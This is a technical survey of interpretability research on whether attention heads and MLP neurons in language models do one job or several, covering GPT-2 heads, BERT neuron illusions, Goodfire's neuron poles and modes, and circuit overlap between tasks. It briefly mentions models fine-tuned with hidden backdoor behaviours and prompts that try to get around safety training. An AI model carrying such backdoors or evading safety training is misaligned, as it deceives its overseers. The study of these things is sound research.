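Luger and colleagues found their clearest example in a head that earlier researchers had identified on a task about line breaks. To write lines of a fixed width, the model must track the length of the current line. The head helps by attending from a line break to the previous one, and it relies on character-counting heads in the previous layer. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw it do two other things. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. The tokenizer also splits many long words, and the head often attends from one piece to another, for instance from "ability" to "interpret".

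The last two behaviours could perhaps be described as a single job, joining the pieces of a split item. Tokens that look different to a reader can produce similar activations inside a head, so Luger and colleagues examined the activations. For the pairs of tokens that produced the head's largest outputs, they recorded the query vector, the key vector and the vector that the head wrote. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

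In all three sets of vectors, line breaks, years and split words formed separate clusters. The labels came from simple rules about the tokens, such as a "1" followed directly by a three-digit number, and did not depend on PCA. The vectors from the answer selection head, which may have only one job, formed a single continuous cloud.

Luger and colleagues use PCA to find hypotheses rather than test them, because two clusters can differ in directions that don't affect where the head attends, and two real jobs can differ only in directions with little variation. But the three behaviours also accounted for most of the text examples they read. Together with the PCA results, this made them "fairly confident" that the head does several unrelated jobs.

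Luger and colleagues are less certain about where each job begins and ends. The head's attention score for a year comes mainly from a feature for the token "1" and a feature for the three digits that follow. When they changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They do not explain the cut-off. Nothing about the two features suggests a limit before 1999, and the tokenizer splits 1987 the same way as 1986. Even though this job is easy to name and to recognize in text, its name was not enough to predict correctly when the head would do it.

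### How common such heads are

The most widely quoted estimate is that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small do more than one job. It comes from the same analysis that found head 10.2. For each of the model's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the highest shares and read the text on which they were active to see whether all ten were closely related. They judged that all ten were related in 14 heads. The other 130, or 90%, each had at least one feature that seemed unrelated to the rest.

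Ten features are a small part of what a head writes. If a head has one prominent job and several minor ones, all ten may belong to the prominent job, so the head appears to have only one. The 14 heads are therefore only candidates for having a single job, and the true share of heads with several jobs could be above 90%.

Other problems make the 90% estimate too high. An annotator who reads ten features can easily miss a general rule that connects them. In head 5.10, all ten features track the subject of the text and raise words related to it. The annotators counted this head among those with several jobs because the subjects were unrelated, but tracking the subject could also be considered a single job. The standard was also so strict that eight heads failed because of only one or two odd features. Accepting them would lower the estimate to about 85%. The ranking uses the length of a feature's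 slice, not how often the feature is active or how much it changes the prediction, so a rare or unimportant feature could disqualify a head.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) reports a much larger census, covering the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B. Oskin ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and sorted each head's attention into twelve operations according to where the attended token was, such as the previous token, tokens two to eight back, an earlier copy of the current token, or content words at least 65 tokens back. The census excluded "sinks", which received 60% of all attention. Sinks are tokens, such as the first one in the text, that heads attend to when they have nothing to contribute.

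One head was nearly pure, meaning that almost all its remaining attention went to one operation. Another 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. For the median head, the most common operation received 23% of the attention. Oskin concludes that every head runs several operations at once.

However, where a head attends is not the same as what it does. The token that L10H7 suppresses may be three positions back or three hundred, so a census of this kind would probably classify the head as diffuse, although a single rule explains most of what it does. Conversely, the census would count two of the line width head's jobs as one operation, because the head usually attends one token back for both years and split words. The census would not count the head's attention to line breaks at all, because it treats line breaks as sinks.

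The number of pure heads also depends on how finely one divides the operations. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure, all attending mainly to nearby tokens. The passages were all fiction, where jobs such as continuing a numbered list or completing a web address rarely come up. Oskin did not ablate the heads to see which operations affected the model's predictions.

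A third survey shows how much is still unknown even in GPT-2 Small. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) predicts each head's output from the average attention between each pair of vocabulary tokens and the average content the head copies from each token. It then ranks the model's 144 heads by how far their actual output differs from this prediction.

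The 20 top-ranked heads include three induction heads and five name movers or backup name movers. Another five move information about a token's position. The directions that encode position contain 90% to 99% of the variation in what each of these five heads writes for any given current token, so they at least seem to write mainly one kind of content. Adler and colleagues tentatively described four more heads, one of them because it wrote the document's topic in all eight of the examples that departed most from the prediction. They could not settle on a role for the last three.

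A head's place in this ranking doesn't show how many jobs it has. A previous-token head scores low because its average output is easy to predict, and a head with several jobs could score low for the same reason if each job depended only on which tokens were present. But the ranking does affect how far to trust the other two surveys, because if researchers cannot name even one job for some of the most distinctive heads in a model they have studied for years, any count of jobs per head is rough. The work of Kissane and colleagues and of Oskin makes it likely that heads with a single narrow role are a minority, at least in these two models, but it doesn't support a precise percentage.

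### Why a head can keep its jobs apart

Researchers usually take a neuron's response to unrelated things as a sign of superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that the same inference fails for attention heads, because a head can write in many directions, while a neuron can write in only one.

If a neuron fires equally strongly on years and on line breaks, it adds the same vector in both cases, so a later component cannot distinguish the two from this vector alone. It also needs the output of other neurons, such as one that fires on years but not on line breaks. The model is then representing both concepts by combinations of shared neurons, which is superposition by definition.

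A head that attends to a single token adds W_OV x, where x is the stream at that token. W_OV is a matrix, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which it can write. In GPT-2 Small this can be as high as 64 for each head. The matrix could, for instance, contain these two terms:

W_OV = u₁w₁ᵀ + u₂w₂ᵀ + …

The head writes u₁ if the attended token carries content in the direction w₁, and u₂ if it carries content in the direction w₂. When u₁ and u₂ are at right angles, a later component that reads only u₁ receives the result of the first job and nothing from the second, without another head to separate them.

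The QK circuit can also keep the jobs separate by giving low scores to pairs of tokens from different jobs. The head then attends from "776" to "1" and from one line break to another, but not from "776" to a line break.

A head's attention weights at each position sum to one, so two jobs that apply at the same position have to share that attention. This has little effect on the line width head, since a token cannot be both a line break and the end of a year. It could matter more for L12H0, where succession and acronyms can apply at the same position.

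The argument shows only that a head can do several jobs without superposition. Other heads might write in the same directions, in which case later components would still have to combine the outputs of several heads. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this is true of the line width head. The clusters in its output show that it writes different vectors for different jobs, but later components may still need the outputs of other heads to read those vectors.

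### Whether the head is the right unit

Counting the jobs a head does assumes that each job belongs to a head. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) tests this assumption on transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors, where the correct computation is known. To predict the next token, a model has to track each factor separately, and the trained models do represent the factors in orthogonal parts of the residual stream.

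Some factors have their own heads, but in other cases several heads together track one factor, or one head contributes to several factors. This happens because the residual stream is a sum, so correct predictions require only that the heads' contributions to each factor add up to the right update. A 70/30 split between two heads gives the same result as a 30/70 split, or as one head supplying the whole update. The arrangement a model learns depends on the statistics of the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training.

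In these models, a single head's attention pattern can look meaningless even when the heads together carry out exactly the computation that theory predicts. The paper recovers this computation by summing, for each factor, what all the heads move into that factor's part of the residual stream. A head that seems to do several unrelated jobs might therefore be doing part of several jobs that only make sense when all the heads in a layer are considered together.

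It is unclear how often this happens in real language models. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, but know of no confirmed example in a large model. (The heads that handle line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku work together, but each one can be understood alone.) *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It splits a model's weight matrices into many small parts, which can each span several heads. In the query and key matrices, most parts had non-zero weights in every head of the layer. The paper calls this weak evidence that heads share computations, since a non-zero weight may have little effect on what the model does.

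### Attempts to split heads

If a head does several jobs, or shares them with other heads, researchers would like to replace it with smaller units that do one job each. Kissane and colleagues attempted this with autoencoders, which have already helped to explain the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had not worked out how the model encodes the position of the repeated name in that task. Kissane and colleagues ablated the features of layer 5 one at a time and found three that mattered. All three depended on whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and".

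To test this without the autoencoder, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the name with outputs from altered prompts. In one set of prompts, they changed every name and added filler text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, relative to zero-ablating the same outputs. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%. The position signal is therefore not a general count such as "second name in the sentence".

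The autoencoders are less successful as a replacement for the heads. Depending on the layer, substituting their reconstruction for the layer's output avoided between 76% and 99% of the extra loss that zero-ablating the layer would cause, so the reconstruction misses some of what the heads do. The autoencoders also describe only what heads write, not why a head attends where it does, and they split induction into hundreds of features that each predict a single specific token, such as "board".

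Multi-token transcoders and Low-Rank Sparse Attention have some of the same limits as the autoencoders. Like the autoencoders, they describe a layer as a large set of units that each write in one direction, which can in principle separate the jobs of a single head and reunite a job that several heads share. Multi-token transcoders combine the attention patterns of the original heads, whereas Low-Rank Sparse Attention learns new QK circuits and shares each of them among a group of units. In both methods, the QK circuits remain about as hard to interpret as those of ordinary heads.

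*Beyond Components* (2025) splits attention heads along singular directions, which come from a standard way of breaking a matrix into parts at right angles to one another. It reports several independent computations in head 9.6 of GPT-2 Small, one of the name movers in the IOI circuit. One direction responds very strongly to the first token of a text and hardly at all to others, and another picks out important entities. These directions may do separate jobs, but the right angles between them are no evidence of that, because singular directions are always at right angles, whatever the matrix does. Even a head that only copied tokens would have many singular directions. Showing that the jobs are separate would require examining what each direction does on ordinary text and showing that removing one leaves the others' jobs intact.

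Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test, with the line width head as a natural candidate. A researcher would look for the weights of three new heads, one each for line breaks, years and split words, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output. If the answer selection head really has one job, a good method should instead return a single unit that writes in many directions. Luger and colleagues list both as open problems. Splitting the line width head would not by itself explain why it stops joining years after 1986, because the new head for years could have the same cut-off.

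## What MLP neurons do in other contexts

An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, whereas an attention head can write in many directions. What a neuron does outside the original task therefore depends on which other texts make it fire and how its vector affects the prediction. For years, researchers mostly studied what makes neurons fire, by reading the text on which each one is most active. An early study of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, showed that this method can mislead.

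### One BERT neuron on different datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the last layer outputs at a special token, which researchers often use to represent the whole sentence, and called each number a neuron. To interpret a neuron, they read the ten sentences on which its value was highest in each of four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other sentences from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels.

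On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to represent song titles. Its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each set is coherent, so a researcher who used only one dataset would have had little reason to doubt the pattern.

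To check whether annotators were imagining such patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed in sets of ten random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether it was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets selected by neuron activation and in 14% of the random ones. Across the four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

They explain this mostly by the way BERT places similar sentences close together in its representation space. The sentences furthest in any one direction are therefore often neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction itself has nothing to do with that topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Each dataset therefore has different sentences at its edge, with a different topic in common. The annotators probably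 also imagined some of the patterns, since one reported 23 patterns in 40 sets and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested how much of a neuron's behaviour carried over between datasets. For each pair of a neuron and a common word, they checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose. It did for 23% to 30% of the pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do track something general.

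The study is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than its wording suggests, because its "neurons" are coordinates of the last layer's output vector, not units inside an MLP block. Random directions in the same space also gave the same result, with both annotators finding patterns in 82% of the sets for those directions. There is reason to expect MLP neurons to behave differently, because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The computation therefore depends on which neuron carries what, which isn't true of the coordinates of a block's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those output coordinates.

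However, the warning about method applies to any component. The top examples from one dataset show the extremes of that dataset, and a set of task prompts is a very narrow dataset. The IOI prompts cover far less of the language than any of the four datasets Bolukbasi and colleagues used.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it writes

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggested that the illusion might not affect some neurons. It studied neurons that each raise the logit of a particular next token, and argued that such a neuron is likely to predict its token whatever the surrounding text is about. The prompts for each neuron came from at least two different parts of the Pile. The paper acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron fired most strongly in only one kind of text.

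This approach starts from what a neuron writes. Shone and Dunlap, in their work for Anthropic in November 2026, applied the same idea to neurons in general. In newer models, such as Llama, each neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and its activation is

SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the stream. SiLU is a function that is close to zero when its input is well below zero, and close to the input itself when that is well above zero. The first factor therefore works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor sets the sign. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w, so a positive activation adds a multiple of w and a negative one a multiple of −w.

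One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which helps the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, the neuron has the same job in both cases, which is to add "John", though it seems to have two unrelated jobs if judged by the text that activates it.

A researcher could easily miss this. An automatically generated description of the text that activates the neuron does not mention John. Looking up the tokens that w raises would not help either, because the gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w. A researcher who found the neuron on questions about the Bible might call it a Gospel-author neuron. That name would be accurate for the task but would not help readers predict what the neuron does in text about computer security.

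The neuron also does not seem to store either fact. More generally, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Each neuron can therefore contribute to many facts. Researchers can find these neurons by testing a single fact, but that test cannot show how widely the model uses them.

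A circuit that Arora and colleagues traced in the same model has a similar gap between task roles and general descriptions. They traced it for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their search returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". The description of one "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is described as responding to words ending in "un". The group names fit what the neurons contribute to this question, but the descriptions are based on their activity on other text.

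Arora and colleagues also tested one neuron from a group called "say a capital" on 50 questions about state capitals. By scaling its activation between zero and twice the normal value, they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases. This is good evidence that the neuron plays the same role across those questions. But the questions all have the same form, so we can't tell from this test whether the neuron does the same for the capitals of countries, or whether it has any role in text that isn't about capitals.

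### What "at once" means

Shone and Dunlap's main statistic is that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the concepts from the neuron's output vector with a tool they call the J-lens. For example, a vector that raised both "John" and words about tornadoes would add two unrelated concepts every time the neuron fired.

The words "at once" limit the claim to a single firing. The John neuron counts as adding one concept, even if the texts it fires on are unrelated. A neuron that added w in recipes and −w in legal documents would also count, because any one firing adds only one of the two. The percentage is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so it can't be used to estimate how many neurons do only one thing across all contexts.

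The result supports the more modest expectation that a neuron found on one task, if it turns up elsewhere with the same sign, is probably pushing the residual stream towards the same concept. The neuron may still fire for a different reason, and later components may use the concept differently. For example, a later layer has to combine "John" with "the Ripper" in one context and with the Gospels in the other.

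When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' output vectors to other layers, the vectors kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This is some evidence that an output vector can be interpreted the same way throughout the model, and it makes it less likely that the vector's meaning in the next layer is unrelated to its meaning in later ones.

In the companion article *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. A neuron adds such a vector by itself, but only in contexts that open its gate. To test whether this is useful in practice, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using each neuron's top-activating passages, automatic description and J-lens readings, then used them for safety tasks without further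 training.

The neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. The neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This may be because it is easier to establish what a neuron writes than when it fires, but that is only a suggestion, since the two tasks differ in many other ways.

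They also studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. A neuron that contributes to a newly trained behaviour may therefore already have had a role in processing ordinary text.

### Positive and negative activations

The sign of an activation matters even more in an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, in which Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata separates them because, by the formula above, the two poles add opposite vectors, and different texts can trigger them. A researcher who sorts examples only by the size of the activation will mix the two and may see an incoherent neuron instead of two coherent poles.

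Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes how this changed the interpretation of the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars in an early image model. Cammarata, who helped make the neuron famous, now thinks it detects shapes rather than cat faces or car fronts. Its positive pole responds to V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the fronts of some cars, and its negative pole responds to round shapes, such as balls and wheels.

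Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definition of success have changed since then, so the difference between the two figures can't be attributed to neurons alone.

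The 90% counts poles, so the share of neurons with a single job must be lower. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would still have two different jobs. The opposite pole of a neuron in a task's circuit is an obvious place to look for an off-task role. Arora and colleagues already include the sign in their labels, so the "say a capital" neuron is L23/N8079-, where the minus marks its negative pole.

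The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before it no longer counts. One neuron fires most strongly on text about the Titanic. Its weaker activations include stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata also found apparent second jobs that were mistakes of the tool. The Titanic neuron often fires where "boat" is about to come next, but the tool looked only at the preceding text and so saw no connection. (An account based on what a neuron writes would have been less likely to make this mistake.)

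Cammarata thinks most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity come from what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its role one step at a time during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". It grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step is reasonable.

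This explains how the neuron came to respond to both, but a researcher who knew only about "iy" would not have predicted that it also fires on "do it yourself". Such a neuron has one function if the aim is to explain how it developed, and two if the aim is to predict what it will do on new text. The 90% figure is more relevant to the first aim, because it allows for responses that grew out of the original one.

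### Grouping a neuron's firings into modes

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its MLP blocks into many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron in each context and how later neurons used its output, which together they call the neuron's subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into clusters, called "modes". Because this method sorts a neuron's firings by subcircuit rather than by the subject of the text, a mode can include texts about different subjects if the neuron plays the same part in each, and texts about the same subject can fall into different modes.

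Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that affected the model far more than the others. When more than one mode mattered, only a few did. Tigges and colleagues still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

Counting a neuron's functions by output vector and by mode can give different numbers. The John neuron has one function by output. But different earlier neurons presumably activate it on a question about password crackers than on one about the Gospels, and different later neurons may use the result, so grouping its firings by subcircuit could divide them into two modes. Both counts are valid, but the output is a better guide to how the neuron affects the prediction, while the modes are a better guide to when it will fire.

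One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado but also has a rare, separate mode for tornadoes. The two may be related, since parts of Colorado have many tornadoes, but nobody would predict the tornado mode from the label "Colorado".

A rare mode is also hard to find by sampling. If it accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's strong firings, a researcher who examines 100 of those firings at random has about a 90% chance of seeing none from the rare mode. Missing it would hardly matter for an account of what the neuron usually does.

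A neuron's rare mode matters more when the neuron comes from a circuit search, because the search selects neurons for their effect on the task prompts, however unusual those prompts are, and does not sample their firings at random. If the task were about tornadoes, a search might return the Colorado neuron, and every firing the researcher saw would come from its rare mode. The finding that most neurons have one dominant mode is therefore reassuring only when the task belongs to that mode, which researchers have to check on other text.

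Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions could predict what neurons do. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions also helped produce text on which neurons fired more strongly than on anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

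The last result is the most useful for studying off-task roles, because it shows that a description can hold for text outside the collection the researchers searched. The 95% figure is weaker evidence that a description is complete, because most random passages probably have nothing to do with the neuron, so a description of the dominant mode alone could score well. A harder test would use only passages from rare modes, or passages that fit the description but do not make the neuron fire.

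These findings all concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions of the neurons also predict activations best in these ranges.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero each time the model ran increased the loss by only 2.9%. They give this as evidence that neurons are "functionally sparse".

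Sparsity of this kind limits how many neurons matter for one token, but each neuron can still serve many purposes. A model could use 8% of its neurons at every token and still use each neuron for ten unrelated purposes, if those purposes rarely came up together. Toy models of superposition rely on this kind of sparsity. The result still makes neurons easier to study, because researchers can ignore most weak activations without losing much.

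*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on 28 November, tested the sparsity claim on many more models. It measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole of each MLP block, and six were mixtures of experts.

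In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed nevertheless rose, because the larger models have so many more of them:

| Dense family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
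| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share is consistent with Goodfire's view that larger models are sparse, but the rising number makes it harder to explain a whole prediction neuron by neuron, even if every neuron has a single function.

According to the reply, Goodfire's own figure may also be atypical. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has one shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. With the shared expert counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If one ranks all the active neurons together, one must keep 12% of them to stay within the same limit, which is still sparse but less strikingly so.

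The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons run only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. As of that post, inneratom-ai had not tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

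Other work gives some evidence that experts make neurons easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) compared neurons in experts with those in dense models using sparse probing, which tests how well a few neurons can predict a concept. The expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the gap widened as models sent each token to a smaller share of their experts. This makes it risky to assume that results on modes from one mixture-of-experts model hold for dense models. Cammarata, however, found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar.

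The results in the reply don't contradict the claim that about 90% of poles have one main job. Counting how many neurons a token needs doesn't show what each neuron does elsewhere, and inneratom-ai left that claim to a later study in which the neurons would be labelled. The reply also didn't test the modes. The evidence for both claims still comes mainly from Goodfire.

An earlier reply is more relevant to off-task roles, although it contains no experiments. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire's results rest on, and suggested testing the method on nonsense text, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, unusual tokens that make models behave strangely, and puzzles whose pattern the model must learn from the prompt.

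Bolukbasi and colleagues raised much the same worry in 2021. If a mode appears only in one kind of text, any count based on a corpus without that text will miss it. The newer methods are less likely to miss a mode than a list of ten top sentences, because they use the neuron's connections and test their descriptions on new passages. But they can find a mode only if something in the data activates it.

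### Addition with no visible sum

Texts that look unrelated can also involve the same operation, as a learned feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how the model adds 36 and 59, using features from a separate network trained to stand in for the model's MLP blocks. Some of these features work like entries in an addition table. One is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it favours answers ending in 5.

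The same feature was active in text with no visible sum. In one example, the model was about to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960 and the journal initially published one volume a year, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. The reference doesn't include 1959, so the model has to supply it. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for a different pair of final digits, the predicted year changed to match.

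Someone sorting the feature's examples by subject would probably have put sums and journal references into separate groups and concluded that the feature had two roles. To see the connection, they would have to work out what the model must calculate to predict the year. Reading examples from several kinds of text could therefore suggest several roles where there is one, whereas for neuron 221 in BERT, reading examples from one dataset suggested a simple role that did not hold elsewhere.

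The result does not show how individual neurons behave, because the feature is part of the network that replaces the MLP blocks. Haiku may use many neurons for the same step of the addition, and each could also have other roles.

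## Components shared between tasks, and whether a circuit is specific to its task

Researchers can also look for what a component does outside its original task by tracing circuits for two tasks and comparing them. If a component appears in both circuits, it does something beyond the first task. How much this reveals depends on why the component is needed for both tasks.

### Two tasks, mostly the same heads

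Merullo and colleagues reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium and also traced a circuit for a task called Colored Objects. A typical prompt gives one solved example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but was right only 49.6% of the time.

The IOI and Colored Objects circuits contain 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) are in both. Heads at the start and end of the circuit play the same roles in both tasks. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated name in IOI and the repeated object ("pencil") in Colored Objects. At the end of the prompt, largely the same mover heads copy the answer, which is a name in IOI and a colour in Colored Objects, so "name mover" is too narrow a label for them. Their relative importance differs between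 the tasks.

The two circuits differ in the middle of the chain. In IOI, three inhibition heads reduce the movers' attention to the wrong name. In Colored Objects, three content gatherers attend to the object in the question and pass on which colour to look for. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the chance level for three colours. Blocking random heads in the same layers left it at 49.9%.

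The inhibition heads are still active on Colored Objects, but they don't help the model answer correctly. They attend to all three colours, and to the answer in the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Replacing their outputs raised the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The negative mover head, 19.1, mostly attends to the first token of the prompt and has little effect.

Merullo and colleagues then forced these four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

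| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes, but it requires knowing which colours are wrong, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium could have solved the task by itself. The result for the negative mover is unsurprising, because that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

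The inhibition heads are more informative, because in IOI they work mainly through the movers. After the intervention, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The link between the two groups therefore also works on Colored Objects, although the model doesn't normally use it well there. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question asks for arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

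### Other tasks and larger models

Merullo and colleagues traced two more circuits in GPT-2 Medium to check whether any two circuits would overlap this much. In the Greater Than task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Of the 18 components in that circuit, three were also in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. In a task about capital cities, four of the circuit's 16 components were also in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. All four were movers, which in this task copy the capital's name from the residual stream at the country's name.

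The 17% to 25% figures are fractions of the new circuit, whereas the 78% is a fraction of all the heads in either circuit. Measured the second way, Greater Than and IOI share only about 7% of their components. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure overlap.

Overlap also shrank in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, IOI and Colored Objects shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Five of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still played the same role on Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover, but they were outside that task's top ten. Counting shared heads can therefore miss a shared method when a model has many heads that can do the same job.

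Tasks that resemble each other more closely give clearer results. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compared how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. In one prompt, the people listed were born in February, March and April, and the model has to give the next person's month. The circuits for all three tasks included heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 and the MLP block of layer 9. Lan and colleagues propose that 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence, 7.11 moves this information to the end of the prompt, 9.1 identifies the latest member, and the MLP block computes the next one.

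They tested part of this account with a prompt in which the months were in order and the numerals were shuffled. Head 4.4 attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral, as a detector of ordered sequences should. This result is better evidence of a shared role than the overlap alone.

*Circuit Compositions* (2024) compared the circuits for ten string-editing operations, such as copying a string of symbols, in a sequence-to-sequence transformer. Operations with similar functions had overlapping circuits, which could be combined to represent more complex operations. However, all ten operations were functionally related by design, so the comparison can't show how much the circuits for unrelated tasks would overlap.

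### Shared method or shared necessity

Li and Subramani object that two tasks may share a component either because they use the same algorithm or because the model needs that component for every task.

In the work by Lan and colleagues, removing head 0.1 from the circuits reduced the logit difference by 44% to 79%, depending on the task. By this measure, it matters at least as much as most of the heads that handle sequences. But it is in the first layer, where it might process tokens in a way that any text requires. The three tasks can't show whether the head is specific to sequences, because they all involve sequences and a general-purpose head would look important on all of them.

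Merullo and colleagues partly answer the objection. They worked out what the shared heads do on both tasks, and their Greater Than and capitals circuits overlapped much less with the original two circuits. But they did not ablate the 25 shared heads on unrelated tasks to see whether performance would drop there too.

### The specificity gap

Li and Subramani ran roughly this test on five models with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and the easy and challenge versions of ARC, a set of school science questions. For each task, they zero-ablated the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They did this once for circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and once for circuits of single MLP neurons.

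Let drop(A, B) be the accuracy that the model loses on task A when the researcher ablates the circuit for task B. Then

specificity gap of A = drop(A, A) − average of drop(A, B) over all other tasks B

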